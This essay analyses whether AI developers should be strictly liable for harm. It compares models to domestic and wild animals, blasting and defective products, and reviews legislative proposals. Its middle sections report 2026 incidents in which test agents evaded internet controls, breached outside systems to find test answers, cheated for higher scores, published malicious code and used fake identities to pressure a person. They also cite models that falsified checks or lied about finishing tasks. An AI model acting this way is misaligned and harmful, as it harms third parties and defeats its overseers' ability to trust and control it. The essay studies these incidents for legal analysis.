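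### Four delegates

A guide dog that steers its owner through a crowd takes over part of a task that affects other people. If it knocks over a toddler, few people would think that the owner had wronged the child by relying on a dog. Tilley could say that the dog only assists, because the owner still gives the commands. But even if the dog did nearly all the steering, passers-by would still be safer than if its owner walked alone, and relying on it would show more concern for them.

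Suppose a thermostat replaces a landlord who used to check the boiler every evening. It fails without warning on a freezing night, and a tenant falls ill. The thermostat cannot recognise a cold tenant, so if complete delegation is a wrong, the landlord committed one when he installed it. Tilley can avoid this result because she accepts that a community may embrace a technology so fully that using it is no longer wrong. Her account then depends mostly on that exception, and she is wary of it herself. Widespread use is poor evidence of acceptance when the people at risk cannot opt out, as pedestrians cannot choose streets without self-driving cars.

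Tilley's argument gives no reason for strict liability when the delegate is an employee, because an employee is a person who can take care. Employers still have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, even if the employers chose and supervised them well. The same rule would be a useful middle course for machines. A company would pay whenever its system caused harm by doing something that would have been negligent in a human worker, and the victim would not have to find a careless engineer. The company would not pay for accidents that a careful worker would also have had.

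The hardest case for Tilley is a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would injure 20. She would make the operators pay for all 20 injuries, because in her view a low risk does not excuse the delegation. But replacing the drivers would spare 80 pedestrians a year, and almost any pedestrian would have chosen it in advance, so it is hard to see how it treats pedestrians as inferiors.

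The 20 may still have a complaint. A human driver might have avoided some of them, just as an attentive driver might have recognised the woman with the bicycle, and they gain nothing from the cars sparing somebody else. This is a good reason to compensate them, but it is Keating's reason, that a few people should not bear the harm from something that benefits many. It applies even if nobody did wrong by building the car.

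Compensating everyone injured by self-driving cars could also delay the change to safer cars. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries where self-driving cars would cause 20. If carelessness causes 60 of the 100, human drivers pay for 60 under a negligence rule, while the self-driving cars' operators pay for all 20 under strict liability. If carelessness causes only 10, the operators of the safer cars pay for twice as many injuries as the human drivers do. Applying strict liability to both kinds of car would remove this distortion.

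### What AI agents did during tests in 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In 2026, two developers and a government institute each disclosed that agents had attacked real outside systems during security tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those systems.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in an internal test got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, mainly to find the test's answers. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the test had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI concluded that the agents had cheated to get higher scores, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission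 and taken up goals from one another. Some agents refused to join in. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic initially described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation in their written reasoning. After a longer investigation, it found two faults in the models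 themselves. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the one they had been given.

The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 test runs with seven models. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities it had created to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but he refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. It warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour was in other conditions,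 but described it as possible, sustained and new.

### Wild or domestic?

An interview in the Harvard Gazette (2026) already applies the animal categories to software, distinguishing domestic AI agents from wild ones and making domesticated agents the goal. Under one part of the legal definition, however, AI agents would already count as domestic, because the Restatement (Second) counts an animal as domestic if custom devotes its kind to the service of people, and AI agents exist only for that purpose. The other part is whether they are likely to injure people unless restrained, which is much less certain. In the 2026 tests, some agents damaged computer systems when restraints were weak, but nobody was hurt.

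Both animal rules, like the rule for blasting, cover only physical harm, so neither would have helped Hugging Face recover the cost of its stolen data. Porcaro (2026) proposed strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, about a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach. He accepts that the limit to physical harm is an obstacle, but thinks courts could extend the doctrine.

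The reason for treating domestic animals leniently is more helpful than the definition. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what to expect of them. Nobody has that kind of experience with a model released last month, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. A keeper who cannot say how his animal will behave has a weak claim to the leniency that dog owners receive, at least if the animal could kill someone. By this reasoning, the wild-animal rule suits a new, highly capable agent that controls physical equipment, such as the one at the waterworks, while the domestic rule suits an agent with a long record in a narrow job, such as booking meeting rooms.

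### What a developer knows after such a report

If a court applied the rule for domestic animals, the victim would have to show that the developer knew of a dangerous tendency. The 2026 reports would be strong evidence of this for the models they describe. Anthropic would struggle to deny that it had reason to know Mythos 5 sometimes pursued a task recklessly, and it had described milder forms of the same faults in earlier publications.

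OpenAI's case raises the question of whose knowledge counts. One of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realize how much the agents were communicating with each other. The English Act treats a keeper as knowing what an employee in charge of the animal knew. If a court applied the same principle to the team that ran the model, OpenAI could not rely on its managers' ignorance.

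The English rule about traits that appear in particular circumstances answers much of a developer's possible objection that it knew only how the model behaved in a strange test, with safeguards off and no honest way to succeed. An owner who knows that a dog bites only when cornered should keep people from cornering it. Likewise, a developer that knows its model becomes reckless when a task is impossible should expect customers to set impossible tasks by mistake.

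The harm must also come from the tendency that the developer knew about. If the model at the waterworks changed the dosing because it had no permitted way to meet a cost target, that looks like the recklessness described in the reports. If it instead misread a faulty sensor, the developer would have learned nothing relevant from the reports, and the victims would have to prove negligence.

Knowledge of one model's tendencies does not automatically extend to other models. The institute recorded unsanctioned actions by only two of the seven models it tested, although it ran the other five far less often. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The developer of those newer models plainly has reason to know of the tendency. A rival that trains its models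 differently may not have reason to know of it in its own models, though after the summer of 2026 it has good reason to check for it.

The domestic rule requires that the dangerous tendency be abnormal for the animal's category. Oddly, this means that the worse frontier models are as a group, the weaker a victim's claim would be. If most of them turn out to be reckless under pressure, recklessness is normal for them, just as butting is normal for rams. Their developers could add that the persistence that makes an agent dangerous also makes it useful. The Restatement's suggestion about dangerous breeds would avoid this problem, as would the wild-animal rule.

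A rule that depends on knowledge also rewards a developer for not looking for problems. Anthropic found its fourth incident only by searching further, and then extended the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity. A company that kept fewer records and ran fewer tests would know less, and so would be harder to hold liable. The words "reason to know" reduce this advantage, since a court can consider what a sensible company would have discovered. The wild-animal rule removes it, because the keeper is liable regardless of what they knew.

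### Where the comparison with animals fails

Nobody designs a tiger, but a developer chooses what to train a model on and which behaviour to reward. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced some of the conduct it later regretted. The developer is therefore more like a breeder who has unintentionally bred aggressive dogs than like someone who buys one. This strengthens the case for making the developer pay, but it also lets victims sue on another ground, that the design was defective.

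An even bigger difference between models and animals is that models can be copied. A vicious dog can be in only one place at a time, but thousands of customers may be running the same flawed model at once. What a developer learns from one copy applies to all of them. The developer can often correct the copies together and can monitor them while they work, which the keeper of an escaped tiger cannot do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, had it been in place, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

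Rachum-Twaig (2020) would base the law of AI-based robots on this continuing control. He thinks that strict liability, negligence and compulsory no-fault insurance are each inadequate alone, and proposes specific duties such as monitoring, emergency brakes and regular software updates. A company that neglected these duties would be presumed negligent. This works well while the developer runs the model, but badly once anyone can download it, because nobody can recall all the copies.

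Unlike tigers, models can also follow instructions and respond to reasons. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. When Anthropic reran one of its incidents with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the group's conduct was unethical, then left the group.

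These findings undercut part of Tilley's argument. She assumed that machines would fail because they could not put what they sensed into a social context, as when the Uber car failed to recognise a pedestrian. But in several of the 2026 incidents, the model correctly identified the problem in its reasoning and carried on anyway. One of OpenAI's agents noted that it should not harm real infrastructure, then resumed after another agent posted "GO". Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when there were stronger hints that its target was real, but its behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

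The case for treating such a model like a wild animal is therefore that it can take account of other people but does not do so reliably. Better training could weaken that case, whereas taming a wolf does not weaken the case for holding its keeper strictly liable. If agents came to respond to other people's interests as dependably as a conscientious worker does, the rule for employers would fit them better than the rule for keepers of wild animals. Their developers would then pay for harm from conduct that would be careless in a person, rather than for every accident.

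## Whether developing frontier AI meets the legal test

The rules for animals apply only to animals, so someone injured by an AI model who cannot prove negligence would do better to rely on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. In a court that follows the Restatement (Third), the claimant would have to show that the developer's activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that the activity is not in common usage.

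Courts have barely considered how the legal test applies to AI. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who must pay when an agent causes damage, or how careful developers have to be. Legal scholars have examined the question more closely, but they disagree. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the "activity", because a court has to decide what the developer was doing before it can decide how dangerous or unusual that was.

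### Training, internal use and release

A company that develops frontier AI trains a model, first on huge amounts of text and then by rewarding it for completing tasks. It also uses the model internally, for example to write code or run experiments. Later it may release the model by selling access or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can run a copy.

Early training is a long calculation that can hardly hurt anyone outside the building. Later training and testing are less isolated because the model uses real software tools, and the 2026 incidents showed that agents can escape a test environment. When developers use the model internally, it can act on still more systems. Ramakrishnan cites a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which developers reported models that got around constraints, falsified checks on their own work, or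 lied about having finished a task.

Internal use fits the legal rule best because the developer runs the model itself, much as a keeper keeps a tiger, and almost nobody outside the company has access to it. A developer that has released a model can argue that it only supplied a dangerous thing for others to use, and courts usually treat suppliers more leniently. Strict liability for internal use would also fill a gap, because product liability, the law of defective goods, hardly applies to a model that the company has not supplied to anybody. Ramakrishnan counts this among the limits of product liability.

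Supporters of strict liability define the activity more broadly. Weil describes it as creating powerful new intelligent systems that nobody understands, which covers all three stages. Porcaro would make both the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it liable for harm from testing or using the model, so a victim could recover full damages from either.

Boston's survey of older cases found that broad descriptions of an activity usually help defendants, and that could happen here. The same work may be described as "making software", which sounds harmless, or as "running an unreleased model that can attack computer networks, with a connection to the internet", which does not. The fairer description is probably the one that matches the decision the company made. A company decides whether to connect a particular model to the internet, not whether to make software in general.

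### What danger remains after reasonable care

Weil's main argument is that nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe. In a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic itself described best practices in AI safety as a subject of original scientific research. A company could therefore follow all the best practices and still release a model that helps somebody shut down a city's power grid. Weil also thinks courts would probably ask only whether the developer ran the standard tests, not whether it was reasonable to train or deploy such a system at all.

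Porcaro reaches the same conclusion from the way models work. A model accepts almost any text and may respond differently to the same input, so its safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Similarly, a careful blaster knows that some debris may land where he did not expect.

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies the six factors of the older Restatement (Second) to a program that health-care providers used to select patients for extra care. The program favoured White patients over Black patients. Henson argues that using it may count as abnormally dangerous, and compares AI with nuclear energy, whose creators also knew that it could do enormous harm but did not fully understand how much. She limits strict liability to harm to people, land and personal property from uses that pass the test. But the program had one narrow task, so it is a poor guide to frontier models.

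Henson's more general argument is that AI is so unpredictable that victims could hardly ever show that the defendant should have foreseen the harm, as negligence law requires. This is a good reason to want strict liability, but it creates a problem under the Restatement (Third), which also requires a foreseeable risk. The claimant would have to argue that the developer could foresee the kind of harm, though not how it would come about. The people who fell ill in the waterworks example could argue this if the company knew that its model sometimes acted in ways its tests had not revealed, and knew that customers were using it to control equipment.

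The 2026 incidents are weaker evidence of residual risk than they first appear. Porcaro calls the OpenAI breach a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity, but what he describes, the testing of an advanced model with few safeguards, sounds like carelessness. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. If ordinary care would have prevented these incidents, they support liability for negligence, and Judge Posner's reasoning about the leaking tank car would count against strict liability. The better evidence is that Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, since a company cannot guard against a fault that the best available tests do not detect.

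The requirement that the danger remain even when "all actors" take reasonable care also makes claims about released models harder. For example, a waterworks that uses a model might reasonably have an engineer approve every change to the chemical dosing. If that precaution would have kept the water safe, the claimant cannot meet the requirement. The claimant's argument becomes easier as companies sell agents meant to work without approval, because a customer who checked every step would lose most of what he had paid for.

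A risk can be worth taking and still be very large. A reasonable firm does not blast when the danger outweighs the value of the work, and the law still treats its blasting as abnormally dangerous. Likewise, if releasing a model can itself be careless, as Ramakrishnan argues, a careful company would never release one that was too dangerous, but the models it did release could still pose very large risks.

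### How low is a low risk?

Anthropic has assessed part of this residual risk. In its risk report, it judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models was low as of July 2026.

Such a rating applies only to the models a company has now. A tiger cub may be safe in a kitchen because it is small, but that does not make it safe to keep tigers in kitchens. If the models of mid-2026 were safe mainly because of what they could not yet do, the rating could become wrong as models become more capable, even if developers took as much care as before.

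The rating also covers only catastrophic harm from misalignment, while a court would consider ordinary injuries and harm that people do by misusing a model as well. And a low risk may still be legally significant. Suppose there were a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll would be 10 deaths a year, far more than a careful blasting firm expects to cause. If the chance were 1 in a million, the expected toll would be one death every hundred years. Both chances could be called "low", so a judge would need a number, or at least a rough range, and nobody has an accident record from which to calculate one.

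Supporters of strict liability can point out, as Weil does, that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement would make it awkward for a developer to tell a court that its work is no more dangerous than other software. But it was about AI in general, including systems that did not yet exist, and a court has to consider the activity that caused the injury.

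On this evidence, a claimant who had to prove that mid-2026 models posed a highly significant risk of misalignment would probably lose. But the evidence is one-sided, because Anthropic was rating its own models.

### Whether the activity is common

Under the Restatement (Third), common usage rules out strict liability, so a claimant who proved the danger would still have to show that developing frontier AI is uncommon. Ramakrishnan thinks this will soon be difficult because he expects dangerous capabilities to spread beyond the handful of companies that now build frontier models. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said in April 2026 that Chinese open-weight models would match the hacking ability of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half.

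If "common" refers to how many people carry on the activity, Ramakrishnan's conclusion seems premature. Even fifty frontier developers worldwide would be far fewer than the firms that blast rock in the United States, and blasting is the standard example of an uncommon activity. The number of developers would have to grow enormously before a strict liability claim failed on this reading.

Under the Restatement (Third), an activity also counts as common if it reaches most homes, as gas mains do. This is a problem for claimants because a court could reach the same conclusion about a company whose chatbot answers questions in most homes, without waiting for capabilities to spread.

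Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, makes an objection that fits this reading. He argues that AI is a platform technology, meaning one on which other people build their own products. That would make it more like the electricity grid than like dynamite, and courts have refused to apply strict liability to power lines. The comparison is a good reason not to hold a developer liable for everything its customers build, but it is less persuasive about the danger. Electricity companies have more than a century of experience with how wires fail, whereas a developer may be unable to predict how its newest model will behave next month.

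Whether the activity counts as common also depends on which part of the developer's work is at issue. Most households have some connection with an ordinary chatbot, but not with an unreleased model running inside a laboratory, and hardly anybody uses a model's ability to design a pathogen. Blasting is not a common activity just because homeowners live in houses built with quarried stone. So the common-usage requirement is a serious obstacle for claims about the release of general chatbots, and a much smaller one for claims about internal use or a few exceptional capabilities.

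Henson would drop the common-usage requirement for AI, along with the factor about whether the activity suits its location. A judge in a state that still uses the six factors could come close to this by giving both factors little weight. Under the Restatement (Third), dropping common usage would remove half of the definition, so a judge could hardly do that and still claim to apply it.

### Drawing a line between capabilities

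The requirement is easier to satisfy if strict liability covers only exceptionally dangerous capabilities, a narrower rule that Ramakrishnan considers. He objects that nobody can say clearly where such capabilities begin. One model can carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, potentially killing thousands of people. Another can find security flaws in sophisticated software, and a third can find them only in simple software. Even if the first ability is abnormally dangerous, it is not obvious how a court should classify the other two.

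Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to distinguish these capabilities is by how likely they are to cause serious harm, and so by how much caution and justification their release requires. Courts already ask this in negligence cases. On this view, strict liability for dangerous capabilities would repeat the negligence inquiry under another name, and judges would be less open about what they are weighing.

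The argument is only half right. A court must estimate how much harm a capability could do to decide whether it is abnormally dangerous, and that estimate is also part of a negligence case. But the court need not decide whether the release was worth the risk, because the Restatement (Third) test excludes an activity's value to the community. It also need not decide what precautions the company should have taken. Those two questions are the harder ones in a case about AI. A court would decide only once whether each kind of capability is abnormally dangerous, and later claimants could rely on that decision.

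Vague boundaries are also common in this part of the law. Courts have had to decide whether petrol tanks and gas pipelines are dangerous enough for strict liability, and legislatures have begun to draw similar lines around AI. Ramakrishnan notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against misuse of the capability in his first example. A line clear enough to trigger a duty to disclose may not be clear enough for deciding who owes a billion dollars, but these statutes show that drawing a boundary for liability is not hopeless.

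A harder problem is that how dangerous a capability is depends on what everyone else does. A model that finds flaws in software may mostly help attackers in one year and mostly help defenders in the next, once they have used similar models to repair their systems. Ramakrishnan expects that it may then be desirable for developers to publish the weights of models with strong hacking abilities, and says that strict liability loses most of its attraction when there is a strong justification for releasing a model. That follows if the purpose of the rule is to discourage release, but not if it is to decide who should bear the loss, since a hospital whose equipment fails in an attack is not helped by other hospitals being safer. Fletcher's point about the streetcar that jumped the tracks would apply to the hospital's loss too.

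Ramakrishnan also proposes making negligence easier to prove. He would allow a jury to infer, without further evidence, that the developer was careless if a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. A judge might go further and make the developer prove that it took care. The people who drank the contaminated water would then no longer have to find the engineer's mistake. This would answer one of Porcaro's main arguments for strict liability, that juries don't have to decipher cutting-edge research to apply it.

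Ramakrishnan's proposal would help victims more than the rule for blasting does in one respect, because it would extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional harm. A company whose data an AI agent had stolen might then recover its losses even though nobody was physically injured. The proposal would help people who cannot prove carelessness that probably occurred, but a developer that could prove it had taken every reasonable precaution would owe nothing, even to people its model had injured.

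### A bill that waits for the catastrophe

Common usage and the line between capabilities are obstacles for judges. A legislature can simply declare that an activity carries strict liability, as Ramakrishnan accepts, and the Future of Life Institute has written a model bill for legislators who want to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause catastrophic harm. The bill defines this as any of the following, in a single event or over any twelve months:

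- the death of at least 100 people;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill treats frontier AI development as ultrahazardous only if such harm occurs. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. Businesses that merely use a model would be exempt, and a developer could not shift liability to them by contract. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for catastrophic harm that it could reasonably have foreseen, even if somebody else had adapted the model.

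The bill's approach differs from the usual legal test, which treats blasting as abnormally dangerous before any harm occurs and makes the blaster pay for small injuries as well as large ones. It has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide in advance how dangerous frontier models are, or classify each capability. Most useful chatbot answers also stay under the ordinary rules, so developers have less reason to make their models refuse to help. And a company that might cause a catastrophe can expect to pay for it, which gives it a reason to be cautious beforehand.

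The bill's threshold is hard to defend as a rule about what victims deserve. Suppose a model's failure kills 99 people and does no other serious damage. Their families must prove negligence or a defect. If one more person dies, all 100 families recover without proving either, although the developer did the same thing and the first 99 families lost just as much. The bill also adds up harm over twelve months, so the family of someone who died in January might not learn until November which rule applied to them. The people in the waterworks example could use the bill only if enough others had fallen seriously ill or the town's water supply had been significantly disrupted.

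A catastrophe is some evidence that the activity was extraordinarily dangerous, but unlikely events do happen, and 99 deaths are nearly as strong evidence. The threshold makes more sense as a political compromise that confines a new and disputed rule to the cases where the public is most likely to accept it.

The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. This threshold is meant to exclude universities, start-ups and makers of narrow tools. It also has the advantage that a company can find out before it releases a model whether the rule will apply.

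However, the number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations. Under the bill, a company that trained a highly capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be strictly liable for any disaster the model caused, while a rival that trained a weaker model with 1.1 × 10^26 could be.

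A lower limit would help until methods improved again, but it would gradually cover smaller developers. A limit based on what a model can do would last longer, but someone would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough, which would bring back Ramakrishnan's problem. The bill already requires that a model be powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. After a catastrophe, nobody could seriously dispute that the model met this requirement, so legislators could perhaps drop the limit on training and exclude small developers by their revenue instead.

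### What lawmakers have proposed

Few of the other proposals would impose strict liability like that for blasting. According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want developers to bear financial responsibility for harm, but argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. That law is mostly negligence and product liability. So politicians who say that AI companies should pay for the damage they do are not necessarily endorsing strict liability.

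Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to go further than the administration. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) sets out the bill's conditions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. Both conditions depend on fault, but the bill would still help victims whom strict liability for blasting leaves out, because it would count stolen data and disabled computers as harm.

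An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability to AI. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products as grounds for a claim. But Reason (2025) quotes a provision that makes a developer liable for failing to use reasonable care, which is a negligence standard. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a Senate discussion draft from March 2026 that would also combine negligence with strict liability, and would allow warranty claims.

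Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. That aim is compatible with either rule, since Congress could give third parties a clear right to sue, or ease their burden of proof, and still require them to show that the developer was at fault.

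The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have given claimants access to evidence and let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm, but claimants would still have had to establish the fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. A manufacturer must pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. The victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, although a court may sometimes presume this, for example when the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. The manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could protect the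 developer of a model whose dangerous behaviour no available test could have revealed. National governments may restrict the defence for some products.

| Law or proposal | What makes the developer liable | Is it strict? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Causing catastrophic harm with a model above the training limit | Yes |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking | No |
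| AI LEAD Act | A defective or unreasonably dangerous product, or lack of reasonable care | Partly |
| Senate discussion draft, March 2026 | Negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Partly |
| CLAIM Act draft | Harm to third parties | Its stated aim leaves this open |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product | Yes, once there is a defect |
| Withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive | Fault, with help in proving it | No |

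Strict liability is less strict for products than for blasting. A blaster's victim only has to show that the blast caused the damage. Somebody injured by a product must also show that it was defective, and if the alleged defect is in the design, American courts often ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have designed it differently. This comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026) also offers a companion bill that bases liability on defects and directs courts to consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release. A developer that did well on all of these would have a strong defence.

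### If the activity fails the test

A court might refuse to call frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, and whether that would weaken the moral case for strict liability depends on the court's reason. If reasonable care removed nearly all of the danger, the moral case would be much weaker. Honoré's theory relies on a special risk to explain why a blameless person owes full damages instead of an apology, and Fletcher's requires a risk above the background level. Keating's argument would still hold, since it covers bursting Coke bottles as well as explosions, but it would apply to AI developers only as it applies to every other business that regularly injures people.

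A claim can also fail because the claimant could not prove how large the risk was, but that failure is weaker evidence of what the developer owes. Nobody yet knows how likely these models are to cause a disaster, and the people with the best evidence work for the companies that would have to pay. Although a court can reasonably require proof before it orders payment, it would be unreasonable for the company to conclude from the lack of proof that it had exposed nobody to an unusual danger, particularly if it had chosen to release the model before finding out how large the risk was.

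Doubts about where to draw the line concern whether judges can draw it consistently. They may be a good reason to leave the task to a legislature, but they do not show that a company owes nothing to the victims of a model that is clearly on the dangerous side of any sensible line.

The requirement that an activity be uncommon has the weakest connection with the moral arguments. There is some connection, because people who all run similar agents may impose similar risks on one another, and Fletcher would leave those losses with whoever suffers them. But a court applying the Restatement (Third) would dismiss the strict liability claim even of someone who had never used AI, because most of her neighbours did. She would have imposed no risk on the developer and could not have avoided the risk it imposed on her, whether or not AI was common.

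## When somebody else misuses the system

A blaster's charge can throw a stone through a roof without anyone else's involvement, but many of the worst harms people fear from AI would happen only if a criminal chose to cause them. A developer can say that it released a useful model and that somebody else committed the crime. Courts usually accept this argument from companies that sell dangerous products, even when the crime was easy to predict.

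### Sellers, users and keepers

In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc.* (1985), a prisoner had shot Irving Burkett in the head during a jail escape, using a handgun small enough to pass as the ornament on a large belt buckle. Burkett argued that designing and selling such a gun was abnormally dangerous. Oregon courts had already imposed strict liability for blasting, burning fields and spraying herbicide from aircraft, but those activities cause harm directly, while a gun that works properly injures nobody until someone fires it. The Oregon Supreme Court suggested that using the gun might qualify as abnormally dangerous, but held that making and selling it did not.

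The Restatement (Third) also attributes the danger of guns to "their improper use" rather than their sale, in a comment that Ramakrishnan quotes. This follows from its test, which assumes that "all actors" take reasonable care. The test therefore leaves out the risk of murder, because a murderer does not take reasonable care.

The law professor Mark Geistfeld, in *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)*, calls this assumption unrealistic and inconsistent with the rest of tort law. Courts sometimes hold a shop liable for carelessly selling a pistol to an escaped convict, because they expect some people to commit crimes. Geistfeld adds that negligence claims against gun dealers often fail anyway, because a dealer can reply that the criminal would have bought a gun elsewhere and so its carelessness made no difference. An AI developer could make the same argument if rival models offered similar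 help, but not if its own model was the only one that could provide it.

A company can be strictly liable even when a criminal causes the harm. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), thieves broke into a site storing about 80,000 pounds of explosives outside Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings two miles away. The Supreme Court of Alaska held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable. Thieves had broken in at least six times before, and an explosion was exactly the danger that storing explosives creates. The court did not require the companies to foresee the details.

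The result was different for a company that no longer had the explosive material. In *Gaines-Tabb v. Ici Explosives USA, Inc* (1996), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a company that they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. A federal district court dismissed the claim, reasoning that the product might have made the crime easier, but the bombers had acted independently and the usual buyers were farmers.

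Most AI companies differ somewhat from both the explosives store and the fertiliser maker. They usually sell access to a model that runs on computers they control, so they can refuse a request or close a customer's account. A gun shop has no such control after a sale. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that courts typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable once a dangerous object has left their control. That reason for leniency is weak while the developer still runs the model. Applying it mechanically would also reward developers for giving up control by publishing a model's weights.

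### A tutor, an e-mail tool and a university

Ramakrishnan uses three examples to argue against strict liability for everything a model enables. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into databases and steals money from somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a model makes it much easier to send large numbers of e-mails, so a criminal can infect more computers with malicious software. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should have to pay in either case just because it released the model, and thinks virtually all courts would agree.

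In the third example, which involves carelessness rather than crime, a university obtains a model's weights and negligently trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. The university may have to pay, but Ramakrishnan sees no reason why the original developer should, unless it had grounds to suspect that the university would be careless. He compares the developer to the maker of a non-defective component that another manufacturer builds into a defective product. Courts have hesitated to hold component makers strictly liable, partly because nobody can insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might contain the part. A general-purpose model has even more possible uses than a component such as a valve or a pump.

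These examples are convincing, but they all involve capabilities that are useful to nearly everyone. Suppose instead that a model can guide a person with no scientific training through making a weapon that could kill thousands, and one user makes the weapon this way. The programming student used a general skill that he could have learned from a book, and he had to plan and carry out the theft himself. The weapon's maker already intended to kill, but he could not have made the weapon without the model.

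Even so, the choice to kill was his, not the developer's. Anyone who thinks the developer should pay for the deaths but not for the stolen cryptocurrency needs a reason to treat the two losses differently.

### What the moral reasons say about enabling

Honoré's theory is little help here, because under it people are not responsible for what follows from somebody else's later intervention. The theft and the killings would therefore not count as the developer's outcomes.

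A developer might weaken this defence by claiming credit for what its users achieve. If a chemist uses its model to find a drug and the developer announces that the model discovered it, the developer can hardly say that a killer who used the same model was solely responsible for the killing. The developer could avoid this inconsistency by giving the chemist the credit.

The defence also becomes less natural as the model carries out more of the attack. If an AI agent chooses the target, writes the software and launches the attack after a one-line request, the user has contributed little besides the decision to attack. That decision is enough to make him a criminal, but it does not show that he alone is responsible, since two parties can both be responsible for the same harm. Honoré's theory might then give the developer some duty to the victims, though not obviously a duty to compensate them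 in full.

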